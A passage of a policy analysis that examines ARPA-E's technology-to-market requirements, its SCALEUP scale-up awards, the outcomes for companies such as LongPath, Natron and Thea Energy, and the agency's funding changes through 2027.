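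ARPA-E recognizes some of these differences in its patent terms, which vary among small businesses, universities and large businesses. A large company generally needs a waiver from the Energy Department to own inventions made with the department's money. But ARPA-E's negotiation slides show the same six-part T2M plan for every team.

### Paying for outreach, and the 2011 audit

ARPA-E must by law spend a minimum amount on technology transfer and outreach, and it passes this requirement on to its awardees. Each team must spend at least 5 percent of its federal money on such work unless it gets a waiver. On the project budget for fiscal year 2025, that would come to $21 million, which would nearly meet ARPA-E's own minimum before counting its spending on advisors.

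The 2025 notice lists what the money can cover:

- travel to energy conferences and to meetings with possible suppliers, partners or customers
- staff or contractors' time spent on T2M plans and market models
- market research reports
- approved patent costs, normally up to $30,000 for each award's inventions

Awards under that notice could range from about $314,000 to $4.5 million, so the minimum would range from about $16,000 to $225,000. On the smallest award, a team could spend the whole minimum on one patent application and comply with the rule without speaking to any customers.

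The current rule came in around the time of the Inspector General's audit. Until January 2011, the law required ARPA-E to spend 2.5 percent of its funds on technology transfer and outreach, but ARPA-E hadn't required its awardees to contribute or to track what they spent. When ARPA-E surveyed the awardees in February 2011, they estimated they had spent $15.3 million, more than the $10.4 million required. The auditors did not consider the estimate reliable because nobody had asked the awardees for receipts. In April, ARPA-E put the 5 percent minimum and a reporting requirement into five new calls for proposals.

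The auditors also visited three awardees and questioned $280,387 in costs at two of them. Most of that, $239,497, was overhead that a small business had charged at a rate no independent party had reviewed. The remaining $40,890 included meetings with bankers to raise capital, work to obtain other government funding, a fee to appear on local television, and meals. ARPA-E's contracting officer considered $39,189 of this remainder legitimate technology transfer and agreed to disallow only $1,701 in meals.

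The auditors objected that federal rules normally don't allow awardees to charge several of these costs directly to an award. A department procurement official told them that ARPA-E should have justified any exception in writing before the awardee spent the money. ARPA-E's new outreach policy also allowed costs such as investor meetings without requiring a justification. The agency accepted the recommendation to check the policy with the department's procurement office and to tell awardees clearly which costs they could charge.

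In January 2012, a Republican opening statement at a House Science Committee (2012) hearing cited the banker meetings and television fee as things that taxpayers should not pay for. The DOE Office of Inspector General testified that month that the business had received about $5.8 million from ARPA-E. All of its questioned direct costs came to about 0.7 percent of that award.

ARPA-E had a reasonable case for paying for the banker meetings. If it expects a company to find its next funding before the award ends, talking to bankers is part of the work. The television fee is harder to defend, since an energy start-up's first customers are unlikely to find it through a local program. ARPA-E's examples of outreach spending in the 2025 notice include meetings with suppliers, partners and customers, but not investors. A cautious team would ask the agency before charging an investor meeting to the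 award, even though its T2M plan has to address funding.

### Guesswork, paperwork and the 2017 recommendation

A draft that takes two or three hours can't contain much evidence. A university team may not yet know which material it will use, let alone what a factory would cost, and it can fill the draft with a large market forecast and a list of companies it has never contacted. If ARPA-E approves the draft and nobody returns to it, the exercise is just paperwork. Holding a team to its early guesses can also do harm, because researchers might drop an unusual idea in favor of one with a market they can describe.

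Planning early is still worthwhile if the team treats its guesses as things to test. The cooler team could find out in a few hours that its result depends heavily on the payback period and the choice of competitor, and it would then know what to ask in its first interviews. A 40-page plan with the same two assumptions buried in a spreadsheet would be less useful.

In its 2017 assessment, the National Academies committee made rethinking T2M one of its five key recommendations to ARPA-E, because teams differed so much in the support they needed and in their likely routes to market. Academic teams, unlike some experienced companies, had found the guidance valuable. The committee encouraged ARPA-E to keep improving T2M but warned against expanding it too much.

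It suggested that ARPA-E consider making full T2M plans optional and encourage the teams most likely to benefit, such as academics, to write them. Other teams would only have to describe the products that might be possible if their technology worked. ARPA-E could also give teams research on obstacles that many of them share, such as regulation. For example, ten teams working on grid equipment wouldn't each have to find out how utilities get approval for new hardware.

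If plans are optional, however, the researchers who know least about customers may be the most eager to skip them and get back to the laboratory. It would be safer for the advisor and program director to decide who needs a full plan. Every team should still do a basic cost calculation, even those with commercial experience, because a company can know its market well and be wrong about what a new device will cost.

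ARPA-E does not seem to have published a direct reply to the recommendation, and its later documents suggest it adopted only part of it. In October 2023, Radhakrishnan and Ridley still told teams to complete and carry out a final T2M plan. The 2025 grid notice also calls for T2M work throughout the project, though small businesses are among the teams most likely to need it.

The agency has done more to adapt the content. Monteiro and colleagues match the type of cost analysis to the maturity of both the technology and its market. For example, a laboratory-stage idea in an unproven market gets a rough feasibility study, while a nearly finished product in an established market gets a comparison of prices and policies. The advisory boards in the 2025 notice also suit the grid, where a new device has to work with equipment owned by many organizations. These changes address the complaint that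 one format doesn't suit every team, though ARPA-E may have made them for other reasons. An experienced manufacturer still has to write a plan, but its advisor can skip teaching it how to interview customers.

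## How SCALEUP awards work

SCALEUP gives some technologies from earlier ARPA-E projects another $5 million to $20 million, over about three years, to find out whether they work at a larger scale and whether a factory could make them. ARPA-E opened the current version, *Seeding Critical Advances for Leading Energy Technologies with Untapped Potential (SCALEUP) Ready*, in October 2024. In the funding notice, the agency explains that even technologies that do well under an ordinary award can face large technical and commercial problems afterward, and may be "stranded in their development path" when the funding stops.

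Advice and introductions can't solve this problem on their own. The team behind the data-center cooler in the earlier example has a prototype that cools one 10 kW rack, and its T2M advisor has arranged a meeting with a large data-center operator. The operator will ask whether a unit a hundred times larger works as well, how well it works with the building's other equipment, how often it breaks down over a year, and whether anyone can manufacture it at the promised price. To answer, the team has to build bigger units and run them for months, which could cost several million dollars. Investors want the same answers before they put up that money.

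ARPA-E wants a scaling project to provide roughly four things: performance beyond the laboratory bench, integration with larger systems, operating data over longer periods, and proof that the product is reliable and can be manufactured. ARPA-E's spending on an advisor's time for one project would cover very little of this testing.

ARPA-E also argues on nationalist grounds that if American companies don't pick up a stranded technology, foreign competitors may take the ideas that US taxpayers paid for and build the industry abroad. It gives no examples, so it is hard to know how often this happens. The argument does help explain why SCALEUP has strict rules about patents and US manufacturing.

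### Who can apply, and with what

An application must be based on an invention that someone either thought of or first made work during an earlier ARPA-E award. The invention must appear in iEdison, the database where recipients of federal money report their inventions, and it must have a US patent or at least a provisional application, a cheaper first filing. ARPA-E makes an exception for some software, such as programs used in manufacturing or on energy infrastructure.

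The applicant doesn't need to have taken part in the original project. A company can buy the invention or take an exclusive license to it, and an option to license it exclusively after winning the award may be enough. One application can combine inventions from several ARPA-E awards if the final product needs all of them.

Universities and national laboratories can join a team but can't lead it, because ARPA-E thinks a business has more incentive and ability to raise money during and after the project. So a professor with a promising prototype has to find a company or start one, and the university has to agree to license the invention exclusively. Although the program is meant to keep technology out of foreign hands, foreign companies can lead a team if they set up a US subsidiary to receive the money and, like every applicant, accept ARPA-E's US manufacturing requirements.

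ARPA-E asks SCALEUP applicants for an early-stage prototype that has worked in a controlled environment, and it describes the projects as "pre-pilot". The eligibility rules don't name a technology readiness level, but on the usual definitions this means starting at about level 4 or 5. Level 7 normally requires a prototype working in real operating conditions, and level 8 a finished and tested system. A very successful SCALEUP project might reach those levels, but a company already there would have little need for a pre-pilot award. ARPA-E also generally won't pay for major construction, so a company that needs its first full-size plant has to find other funding for it.

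### Partners

ARPA-E no longer accepts companies that apply alone. Each applicant needs a project team and at least one outside "commercialization partner", which could be a customer, supplier, manufacturer, distributor or strategic investor (a company that invests in technologies it may want to use or sell). ARPA-E prefers at least one partner that can represent the target customer. The partner doesn't have to join the project team, but ARPA-E expects it to take an active part, for example by contributing cash, a test site or some of its intellectual property.

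At least one commercialization partner must sign a letter of intent setting out its role, its authority in the project and any restrictions. The letter should also state whether the partner will commit a specific minimum sum. For the cooler, a letter in which a data-center operator promises a room, an engineer and twelve months of access would be worth much more than one in which the operator only expresses enthusiasm for the technology.

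A team can also bring in a "financial partner", such as a venture capital firm or a philanthropy, to pay some or all of the team's share of the costs. Financial partners don't do any of the research. They are optional, but ARPA-E considers them when it chooses winners, so a team without one may be at a disadvantage.

### From the first conversation to the decision

ARPA-E encourages, but doesn't require, companies to discuss their projects with a T2M advisor before applying. The advisor might point out, for example, that a company's license isn't exclusive or that its partner is too remote from the eventual customer. Apart from this informal contact, the rules allow applicants to communicate only with the grants officer until ARPA-E announces its selections.

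The earlier job notice showed that ARPA-E employs a T2M advisor for SCALEUP who also recommends which applicants to fund. If the same person holds the early conversations, a company that makes a good impression could have an advantage before anyone reviews its application. ARPA-E could avoid this by having a different advisor hold them.

The application itself is substantial. Along with a technical description, budget and letters, the company fills in a workbook on its progress so far. ARPA-E asks for:

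- the original project's goals, what it achieved and the targets for the next stage
- follow-on funding since the original award, and total product sales
- the company's past finances and its projections, both with and without the SCALEUP award

Applicants also choose one of eight scaling categories, such as chemical processes, materials or software, and ARPA-E uses that category to match them with reviewers. This is sensible because an expert on battery chemistry may know little about running a battery production line.

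The reviewers send written comments, and the company can reply with two pages of text and one page of images. About 80 days after the application, ARPA-E notifies the finalists, who then present their projects to its staff in person or online. In the 2023 round, these sessions could last up to three hours, and ARPA-E also invited some of the commercialization partners (ARPA-E, *Seeding Critical Advances for Leading Energy Technologies with Untapped Potential 2023*, 2023). The final decision under SCALEUP Ready should come about 80 days after the finalist stage.

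ARPA-E bases that decision only partly on reviewers' opinions. It also applies "program policy factors", considerations beyond the merit of the individual application. One lets it favor a team that offers more than the minimum cost share. By February 2025, ARPA-E had modified the notice to clarify these factors. A company that loses can apply again with the same invention after six months, and ARPA-E expects it to improve its technology, team and commercial strategy in the meantime.

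### Milestones and the team's share of the costs

ARPA-E negotiates quarterly milestones and go/no-go points with each winning team, much as it does for an ordinary award. For the cooler, an early milestone might be a 100 kW unit that matches the prototype's efficiency, and a later one might be six months of operation at a partner's site with no more than a set number of failures.

Cost share is mandatory, according to ARPA-E's official listing, but teams don't have to pay anything for roughly the first year. After that, the normal minimum is 33.3 percent of the total project cost. The minimum falls to 20 percent if the applicants are all small businesses, or if a small business leads the team and small businesses do at least 80 percent of the work.

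The 80 percent rule can discourage a company from sharing the work. Suppose a start-up wins $10 million and does nearly everything itself. It must find another $2.5 million, for a total budget of $12.5 million. If it gives a quarter of the work to a large manufacturer, the rate rises to 33.3 percent and the team must find about $5 million. Even if the manufacturer is the partner the start-up needs, the start-up has a reason to keep the manufacturer's role small unless the manufacturer contributes at least some of the extra $2.5 million.

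Teams can pay in cash or in kind, for example with staff time or the use of a building. They can also use state or local money that didn't originally come from the federal government. They can't count other federal funding, revenue they expect after the project ends, or money they hope to make from selling the project's assets. The lead company is legally responsible for the whole amount, so if its investor backs out mid-project, the company has to find a replacement.

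The first-year delay in cost sharing gives a company time to show investors some results, but how much it helps depends on the payment terms. Take a three-year, $15 million project that spends the same amount each year and has a 33.3 percent cost share. If the team has to make up for the first year later, it must contribute $5 million over the last two years, which is half of all spending in that time. If the percentage applies only to later costs, the team owes about $3.3 million. Either way, a company whose award ends early still owes a share of first-year costs, because the general cost-share rules require it to contribute at least its percentage of everything spent up to that date.

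Companies also take a risk if they start work before the award begins. Once ARPA-E selects a project, the company can spend money on it during negotiations, but ARPA-E may not repay that money if the talks fail or the final award is smaller than expected. It won't repay anything spent before selection. A start-up short of cash may therefore have to wait until the agreement is signed before its engineers can start.

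### From fixed rounds to rolling applications

ARPA-E opened the first SCALEUP round in 2019 and held others in 2021 and 2023. The program's basic aim has hardly changed. ARPA-E described it in the original solicitation, and again in 2023 and 2024, as support for scaling "high-risk and potentially disruptive new technologies". SCALEUP Ready differs from the 2023 round mostly in how companies apply and who qualifies.

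| | 2023 round | SCALEUP Ready |
|---|---|---|
| When companies can apply | Within six weeks of the announcement | At any time while the notice is open |
| First step | Concept paper of up to four pages | Optional talk with a T2M advisor |
| First submission to final decision | About 10 months | About 5 months |
| Companies applying alone | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Patent or patent application | Not required | Required, except for some software |
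| Licensed inventions | Any license | Exclusive license |
| Planned funding | About $100 million in total | About $50 million a year |

ARPA-E gives few reasons for the individual changes, but it is fairly clear that fixed rounds could leave teams waiting too long for funding. A team that finished its ordinary award just after the 2023 deadline might have had to wait two years for another chance, and few start-ups can pay their staff for that long. Under the rolling system, such a team can apply when its prototype is ready. The ARPA-E listing, last updated in May 2026, shows a closing date of September 2029, although the agency expected to revise the notice about once a year.

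Dropping the concept paper saves time for strong applicants, but a company with a weak idea could now skip the optional conversation and spend weeks on a full application before finding out. In 2023, it could have learned this after writing four pages. ARPA-E did make the full application somewhat less work by dropping a six-minute pitch video and cutting the summary slides from 13 to 3.

The ban on applying alone closed a loophole. In 2023, ARPA-E required a commercialization partner but let a company that applied by itself act as its own partner. That might make sense for a large manufacturer that would use the product in its own factories, but it also let a start-up vouch for demand for its own product, even though the partner was supposed to check that demand.

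The stricter patent and license rules probably have a similar purpose. A manufacturer won't want to spend $20 million on a technology that its competitors can also license, and if a company hasn't filed for a patent, others may be able to copy its results freely. But some useful work no longer qualifies under these rules. For instance, a team might prefer to keep a manufacturing method secret, since a patent would require it to publish the details.

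Rolling applications also make it harder to compare projects. In a fixed round, ARPA-E could compare all the finalists and pick the best. Now it has to decide on a good application in November without knowing whether a better one will arrive in March. If it spends too much early, it may have nothing left for the March applicant, but if it holds money back, it may turn down a company that needed the award to survive.

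### What $50 million a year buys

This choice is difficult because the program is small. ARPA-E plans to award about $50 million each fiscal year, if Congress provides the money. The table shows how many equal-sized awards this would fund and what each team would have to contribute over the whole project.

| Award from ARPA-E | Team's contribution at 20 percent | Team's contribution at 33.3 percent | Awards per year |
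|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $1.25 million | $2.5 million | 10 |
| $10 million | $2.5 million | $5 million | 5 |
| $20 million | $5 million | $10 million | 2, with $10 million left over |

The actual number is likely to be near the lower end. In the 2023 round, ARPA-E expected to make five to eight awards with about $100 million, an average of $12.5 million to $20 million each. At that size, $50 million a year pays for two to four awards. The new version also isn't much of an expansion, since repeating the $100 million round every two years would have cost the same.

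By comparison, about 100 ordinary ARPA-E projects probably finish each year (a third of the 300 or so under way), and technologies from hundreds of older projects may also qualify. Most of the finishing projects won't deserve a SCALEUP award because the technology failed or someone else is already paying to develop it. But even if only one in ten is worth scaling, the program would have to turn away more than half of those in a typical year. For the teams turned away, the advisors' help finding other funding matters as much as it did before SCALEUP existed.

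The same $50 million could instead pay for about 20 ordinary awards of average size. It equaled about 12 percent of ARPA-E's project funding in fiscal year 2025, and would have been about 31 percent of the $160 million the administration requested for 2026. Under a budget that small, ARPA-E would probably have to cut SCALEUP or fund far fewer new ideas, which would eventually leave it with less to scale up.

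Smaller awards would help more companies, but they might leave a technology without funding again at a slightly later stage. Williams listed scale-up and then full-scale production among the funding gaps, and SCALEUP addresses only part of the scale-up gap. A company that finishes its project successfully may still need to raise $100 million for a factory. ARPA-E hopes the test results will persuade private investors to pay for it.

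### The case for and against requiring a private partner

A partner's involvement gives ARPA-E evidence its staff can't produce themselves. Reviewers can judge whether the cooler is likely to work, and an advisor can estimate its value to a buyer. But a data-center operator that gives up floor space and an engineer's time shows that it takes the product seriously. It will also notice practical problems, such as a pump that nobody can reach for repairs, while the team can still change the design. If the tests go well, the company may already have its first customer.

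The strength of this evidence depends on what the partner commits. A letter of intent isn't an order, and a large company can sign one while committing almost nothing. It might even sign to monitor a technology that threatens its own products. The rule requiring partners to state any financial commitment helps reviewers judge how serious a partner is, and they could reasonably give very little credit to a letter that commits no money, equipment or staff.

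A more serious objection is that the companies best able to find partners may be the ones that need ARPA-E least. Imagine three companies that each want to run a $12.5 million project with $10 million from ARPA-E:

- A battery company has an investor who would pay for the whole project anyway.
- A cooling company has an investor who will put in $2.5 million, but only if someone else pays the rest.
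- A carbon capture company has no partner, because nobody in its market has to pay for capturing carbon yet.

The award matters more to the cooling company, which can't run its project without it. For the battery company, public money mostly replaces private money, although it might speed up the project or let the company test a riskier design. But both companies can produce a good letter from an investor, and the battery company's may well be better. If the battery company's investor offers more than the minimum cost share, ARPA-E can count that in the company's favor.

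This would also be hard to reconcile with the agency's legal purpose. Congress told ARPA-E to work in areas that industry is unlikely to take on by itself because of technical and financial uncertainty. If an investor would have paid for the whole battery project, that suggests industry was willing to take it on.

ARPA-E doesn't seem to have replied to this objection directly, but some of its rules could reduce the problem. In its workbook, it asks applicants for financial projections with and without the award, which is the right comparison. In 2023, ARPA-E also reserved its largest awards for applications with significant risks both in the market and in turning the technology into a product. The battery company should have had trouble showing that it faced those risks if its investor was already convinced. Delaying the cost share helps the cooling company in particular, because a cautious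 investor can wait for the first year's results.

However, applicants write the projections and have an incentive to make their prospects without an award look poor. ARPA-E could get better information by separately asking the investors what they would do if the company didn't win an award. The investors might exaggerate too, but they would at least have to put a claim in writing. ARPA-E could also track the finalists it rejects. If most of them raise the money elsewhere and run much the same project, the program is probably choosing companies that didn't need an award.

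The carbon capture company is a harder case. Its technology could be valuable if the law or the price of carbon changes, and by then it may be too late to start scaling it up. But ARPA-E can fund only a few awards a year, so it has to reject most applicants, and the lack of an interested customer is a better reason than most. The preference for extra cost share is harder to defend. A minimum contribution already shows that a partner is serious, and rewarding larger ones pushes ARPA-E toward the companies whose investors were most willing to pay without ARPA-E's help.

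## The SCALEUP awards made so far and what came of them

Between September 2020 and July 2026, ARPA-E chose at least 25 companies for SCALEUP awards worth roughly $296 million. Most of the awards are too recent to judge. The companies in the first round have had the most time to show results, and their results differ widely. The Department of Energy offered LongPath Technologies a loan almost 38 times the size of its award, while Natron Energy closed in September 2025.

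| Announced | Companies and awards ($ million) | Total | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2020 to early 2021 | Natron Energy 19.9; Sila Nanotechnologies 10; 24M Technologies 9; Switched Source 8.56; Ionic Materials 8; LongPath 5; Bridger Photonics 4.6; Cambridge Electronics 4.32; AutoGrid 2.25; SkyCool Systems (amount unclear) | About $71.6 million without SkyCool | Natron closed in 2025; by June 2024, Sila and LongPath were in line for much larger federal support |
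| November 2022 | InventWood 20; Kent Houston Offshore Engineering 17.5; Niron Magnetics 17.5; Imagen Energy 12; Quidnet Energy 10; Via Separations 9.75; Ampaire 9; CorePower Magnetics 5 | About $100.8 million | By June 2024, ARPA-E had supported work in the fields of at least seven |
| June 2024 | Ion Storage Systems 20; AeroShield Materials 14.5; Antora Energy 14.5; Queens Carbon 14.5 | $63.5 million | Three-year projects would end in mid-2027 or later |
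| April to July 2026 (SCALEUP Ready) | Lithios and Deep Isolation, up to 40 together; Thea Energy 20 | Up to $60 million | Too early for results |

Accounts of the first round differ on the number of winners. *DOE Selects 8 Companies to Commercialize Clean Energy Technologies; Jennifer Granholm Quoted* (Cooper, 2022) counts nine projects. *ARPA-E's new focus* (St. John) names ten companies, and *Federal Energy RD&D* (Cunliff and Nguyen, 2021) reports that ARPA-E picked ten projects from 22 semifinalists.

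The tenth is probably SkyCool, which makes cooling panels for air conditioning and refrigeration. According to the Department of Energy's *DOE Announces an Additional $47 Million in Funding for Commercial Scaling* (2021), ARPA-E had announced $24 million in "Fast Track" awards in September 2020 because the pandemic had disrupted the companies' other sources of money. Natron's and Bridger's awards make up all of that $24 million, and the seven awards listed in Energy-Storage.news' *US$47m funding from US Department of Energy for disruptive tech* make up the additional $47 million, so SkyCool's award must have come separately.

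### Fewer companies, larger awards

The average award has grown about two and a half times since the first round.

| Round | Awards with known amounts | Smallest | Average | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | 9 | $2.25 million | $8.0 million | $19.9 million |
| 2022 | 8 | $5 million | $12.6 million | $20 million |
| 2024 | 4 | $14.5 million | $15.9 million | $20 million |
| 2026 | 3 | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million |

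(For 2026, the table assumes that Lithios and Deep Isolation each get $20 million. That is the most SCALEUP Ready allows, so their combined $40 million leaves no other way to split it.)

The largest award has stayed about the same size, but ARPA-E has stopped making small ones. AutoGrid's $2.25 million was slightly less than an average ordinary ARPA-E award. It went toward software that coordinates batteries and other small power sources, which costs much less to scale up than a factory. The 2024 and 2026 winners all make physical products or materials. The $60 million for the three companies chosen in 2026 would have funded seven or eight companies at the first round's average. Larger awards let each company build something closer to commercial size, but ARPA-E then loses more of the program's money with each failure.

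These figures are what ARPA-E announced when it selected the companies, before negotiating final terms. The Department of Energy (2024) listed the fields that the second round "went on to support". The list matches seven of the eight companies from 2022 but leaves out membranes, which Via Separations makes. This could be an oversight, or the company may never have signed an agreement. ARPA-E could clear this up by publishing the signed amount beside each selection.

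The gap between selection and contract now matters more. According to the EFI Foundation (2026), an energy policy group, the Energy Department canceled 345 projects in 2025, a record, and had yet to finalize many of the new awards it had announced. Those figures cover the whole department, so they don't show that any SCALEUP award fell through. Congress responded in its 2026 spending law by forbidding the department to end an award on the grounds that it no longer fits agency priorities.

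### LongPath: proving a product across an oil field

LongPath, based in Boulder, Colorado, sells continuous monitoring for methane leaks. Oil and gas companies usually inspect their sites only periodically, so a large leak can go unnoticed for months. LongPath's first ARPA-E funding paid for pilot projects, which suggested that continuous monitoring could prevent far more leakage than inspections do. In St. John's article, co-founder Greg Rieker acknowledged that the service "might cost a little bit more", but expected customers to save money by finding and fixing leaks.

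A few pilot sites weren't enough to prove that for a whole oil field. The $5 million SCALEUP award was for a network in the Permian Basin, in the southwestern United States, covering 700 square miles and more than 850 oil and gas facilities. LongPath also planned to reduce the cost of the system, add services that customers would pay for, and measure how much better continuous monitoring was than inspections. The company thought the network could cut emissions from production across the basin by 60 to 80 percent.

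By June 2024, according to the Department of Energy, LongPath's technology could detect over 90 percent of methane leaks of at least 0.2 kilograms an hour from nearly a mile away. The department did not report how many facilities the network had reached or how far emissions had fallen, which would be better measures of the service's value. The department's Loan Programs Office had also given LongPath a conditional commitment of $189 million, which becomes a loan only if the company meets the office's conditions.

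LongPath's next big source of money was therefore another part of the Department of Energy. ARPA-E had been preparing for this since at least 2021, when the head of the loan office asked four SCALEUP winners on stage how the program could get them ready for a loan. The department also selected Sila, which makes battery materials, for up to $100 million toward a factory in Moses Lake, Washington, after its SCALEUP award. Both companies may have also raised private money, but these examples are weak evidence that SCALEUP persuades private investors to take over.

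### Natron: a working factory and no next investor

Natron's $19.9 million award in the first round was more than a quarter of the round's total. The company made sodium-ion batteries, which avoid some of the mining and fire problems of lithium-ion batteries. ARPA-E had funded its research before SCALEUP.

Natron's chief executive, Colin Wessells, told the ARPA-E Summit in 2021 that the award would let the company replicate its first assembly line. He said that if the line ran reliably and costs were low enough, Natron could copy it up to 20 times in a much larger factory and justify asking for more private investment or loans. He hoped to reach that point within 18 months.

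Natron took about three years to open a commercial plant in Holland, Michigan. The factory started up in spring 2024 and was the first commercial-scale sodium-ion plant in the United States, according to Latitude Media's *Facing liquidity problems, sodium-ion startup Natron Energy closes its doors*. The Energy Department presented it as a SCALEUP success that June. Natron then announced a $1.4 billion factory in North Carolina, which Construction Dive reports would have created more than 1,000 jobs.

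Natron never raised the money for it. Battery News' *Natron Energy Ceases Operations* (2025) reports that the company sought capital from existing and new investors until the end of August 2025. Natron closed on September 3, shutting its Michigan plant and California headquarters and cutting 95 jobs, according to ESS News' *US sodium ion specialist Natron Energy ceases operations* (2025). The company blamed financial challenges in an internal memo, which Marshall's *Battery maker building $1.4B ‘gigafactory’ goes out of business* (2025) reported.

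The investors' refusal has several explanations. Fudzilla's *Natron's sodium-ion dream dies after 12 years* (2025), citing the Raleigh *News & Observer*, reports that Natron had $25 million in orders it couldn't fill because its batteries lacked certification from UL, a product-safety organization. Certification usually takes months, and the investors would not wait. The market also looked less promising. The research firm Benchmark forecast in September 2022 that sodium-ion would make up 6.8 percent of battery storage in 2030, but later lowered that to 3.8 percent, according to Energy-Storage.news' *The bar is going up and up*. Nearly all the world's sodium-ion factories were in China.

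The climate news site Grist instead points to Trump's reelection, which it says made investors less interested in electric vehicles. That may have contributed, but it doesn't explain why Natron could not deliver on orders it already had. Those orders were also worth less than 2 percent of the planned factory's cost.

SCALEUP helped Natron get a production line running, the problem Wessells described in 2021. Natron then failed at the next two steps, certification and raising money for a factory that would cost 70 times its SCALEUP award. An advisor could help with certification by urging a company to start early, and ARPA-E may have given Natron that advice.

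### Thea Energy: private money first

Thea Energy is developing a stellarator, a fusion device that uses magnets to hold extremely hot gas in place. Stellarators usually need magnets with complicated twisted shapes. Thea wants to instead use many simple flat coils, which a factory could mass-produce, and adjust them with software.

The coil technology came out of BETHE, an ARPA-E fusion program. Thea spun out of Princeton University and the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory in 2022. According to Thea Energy (2026), the company has since revised the coils more than a hundred times and settled on a final design. It will use the $20 million from SCALEUP to expand its manufacturing and testing for what it calls the first US production line for magnets of this type. Thea hopes to sell the magnets to other fusion companies and to other industries.

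Private investors had put $100 million into Thea before ARPA-E announced the award in July 2026. Thea had also won a place in another Energy Department fusion program and six smaller awards from the department.

Given the timing, Thea may not have needed the award. Its first large machine, Eos, will use about 300 of these coils, so it would have had to produce them in quantity anyway. Its share of the SCALEUP project's costs should be between $5 million and $10 million, which it can easily afford.

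The best argument for the award is that it may change what Thea builds. With $100 million and a fusion machine to finish, Thea might make only the magnets it needs. With another $20 million, it can build a production line large enough to supply other companies, including competitors. The private investment also gives ARPA-E some reassurance that Thea will survive long enough to use the line. Thea's projections with and without the award could show whether it would otherwise have built a smaller line, but the announcement doesn't mention them.

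### The proposal to triple SCALEUP's budget

In August 2026, the National Academies recommended that Congress raise SCALEUP's funding from roughly $40 million a year to $120 million, on top of ARPA-E's overall budget. The lower figure is consistent with the first three rounds, in which ARPA-E selected companies for awards totaling about $236 million, or about $39 million a year if spread over fiscal years 2019 to 2024. At $20 million per award, $120 million would pay for six awards a year instead of two.

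The main reason Lowry's announcement gives is that energy companies have few other sources of funding at this stage. The committee called SCALEUP a critical source of money for companies on their way to market. Its report, quoted in *Trump funding cuts threaten US energy innovation, National Academies warns* (Hiar, 2026), describes ARPA-E's investments as "enabling hand-off to funders with more resources".

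This is a good argument that companies need the money, but it doesn't show that SCALEUP awards work. The National Academies had asked the committee to evaluate how effectively the program turns prototypes into deployable products, as far as the data allowed, but there was little data. When the report came out, the only SCALEUP projects likely to have finished were from the first two rounds.

Comparing the ten first-round winners with the 12 semifinalists that ARPA-E turned down would give only weak evidence of whether the awards helped, because the groups are so small. Suppose seven of the winners and five of the others later raised a large investment. Even if the awards had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 18 percent of the time. ARPA-E presumably also chose the stronger companies, which would widen the gap further.

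The individual companies' histories are more useful for finding out where projects get stuck. Certification may be one such place, judging by Natron's history. The committee also recommended that ARPA-E do more to publish the lessons from projects that miss their milestones. SCALEUP would be a sensible place to start because each project costs so much.

ARPA-E has not always spent what it planned, which is also some evidence against tripling the budget. In the 2023 round, it chose four companies for $63.5 million, out of about $100 million planned. It planned to spend about $50 million a year under SCALEUP Ready, but it made the first selections about 18 months after applications opened, and the three announced by July 2026 add up to at most $60 million.

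ARPA-E may have been cautious while its own budget was uncertain, or may still have been reviewing other applications. Too few companies may also have a promising technology, an outside partner and enough money for their share of the costs. In that case, extra funding would do more good if ARPA-E also relaxed some of its conditions or helped companies meet them. Before asking for the full $120 million, ARPA-E could publish how many applications it thought worth funding but rejected for lack of money.

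### A smaller agency and a new emphasis

The House Appropriations Committee put ARPA-E's funding for fiscal year 2026 at $350 million, $110 million less than the year before. President Trump signed the appropriations law on January 23, 2026, according to *A Brief Guide to FY2026 Appropriations* (McCormick, 2026). The administration again asks for about $200 million for ARPA-E in the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*.

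| Fiscal year | Stage | ARPA-E budget |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Enacted | $460 million |
| 2026 | Administration's request | $200 million |
| 2026 | Senate proposal | $414 million |
| 2026 | House proposal | $350 million |
| 2026 | Enacted | $350 million |
| 2027 | Administration's request | $200.3 million |
| 2027 | House subcommittee's bill | About $300 million |

The figures for the House and Senate proposals for 2026 come from the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The 2027 House figure follows from the $50 million cut reported in Hill Heat's *Full Committee Markup of FY27 Energy and Water Development and Related Agencies* (2026). The Energy Department told Grist that its proposed 2027 cut "demonstrates fiscal discipline".

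The department plans to continue SCALEUP in 2027 but doesn't give an amount. It also plans to hold ARPA-E's general call for energy ideas, which comes every three years, and up to two calls on specific problems. Its budget request would give ARPA-E about $160 million for all its projects. A $120 million SCALEUP program would leave only about $40 million of that for new research, so it matters that the National Academies asked for the $120 million on top of the existing budget.

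ARPA-E's stated reasons for its choices have also changed. In 2024, the Energy Department presented the awards as a step toward "net-zero goals" and said Antora's heat-storing batteries would help industry cut its emissions. In 2026, Thea Energy said ARPA-E had looked for mature, scalable technologies that would strengthen domestic energy supply chains. *DOE to award $100 million in grants amid science funding cuts* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) says SCALEUP Ready escaped the administration's pause on green subsidies because it counts as industrial infrastructure and national security.

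The companies chosen in 2026 fit this description. Lithios plans to extract lithium, which is needed for batteries, from low-grade salty water in the United States. Deep Isolation makes canisters for storing nuclear waste and burying it in deep boreholes. It will test a full-scale system, without radioactive material, in Cameron, Texas. According to World Nuclear News' *Deep Isolation selected for new US federal support*, the reactor company Westinghouse will be the first customer and help seek regulatory approval for the canister, and the oilfield company Halliburton will lead the drilling.

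Some earlier winners would fit too. Niron's magnets don't need rare earths, and Ion Storage Systems promised to make its batteries in the United States. A company developing floating offshore wind turbines, like one of the 2022 winners, would probably find it harder to win now. Companies need several years to get from an ARPA-E prototype to a SCALEUP application, and by then a new administration may not accept the original reason for funding a good technology.

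Companies that win an award may also have fewer sources of funding afterward. The department's Office of Clean Energy Demonstrations, which funded large first-of-a-kind projects, received $50 million in fiscal year 2025 and nothing in 2026. The House subcommittee's 2027 bill would also take back $2.8 billion in infrastructure-law money from that office and several other energy programs. The same law provided $100 million for Sila's factory.

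## What evaluations show about ARPA-E's help to awardees

Three evaluations support parts of the claim that winners of ARPA-E awards later file more patents and raise more private money than companies ARPA-E turns down, but none shows how much the advisors contribute. Their effect is hard to isolate because a winning team also gets money, a government endorsement and a demanding program director, and ARPA-E chose teams that already looked promising. Better evidence on advice comes from other programs, in which researchers compared firms that got advice with similar firms that didn't.

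### The 2017 assessment: more patents for the money

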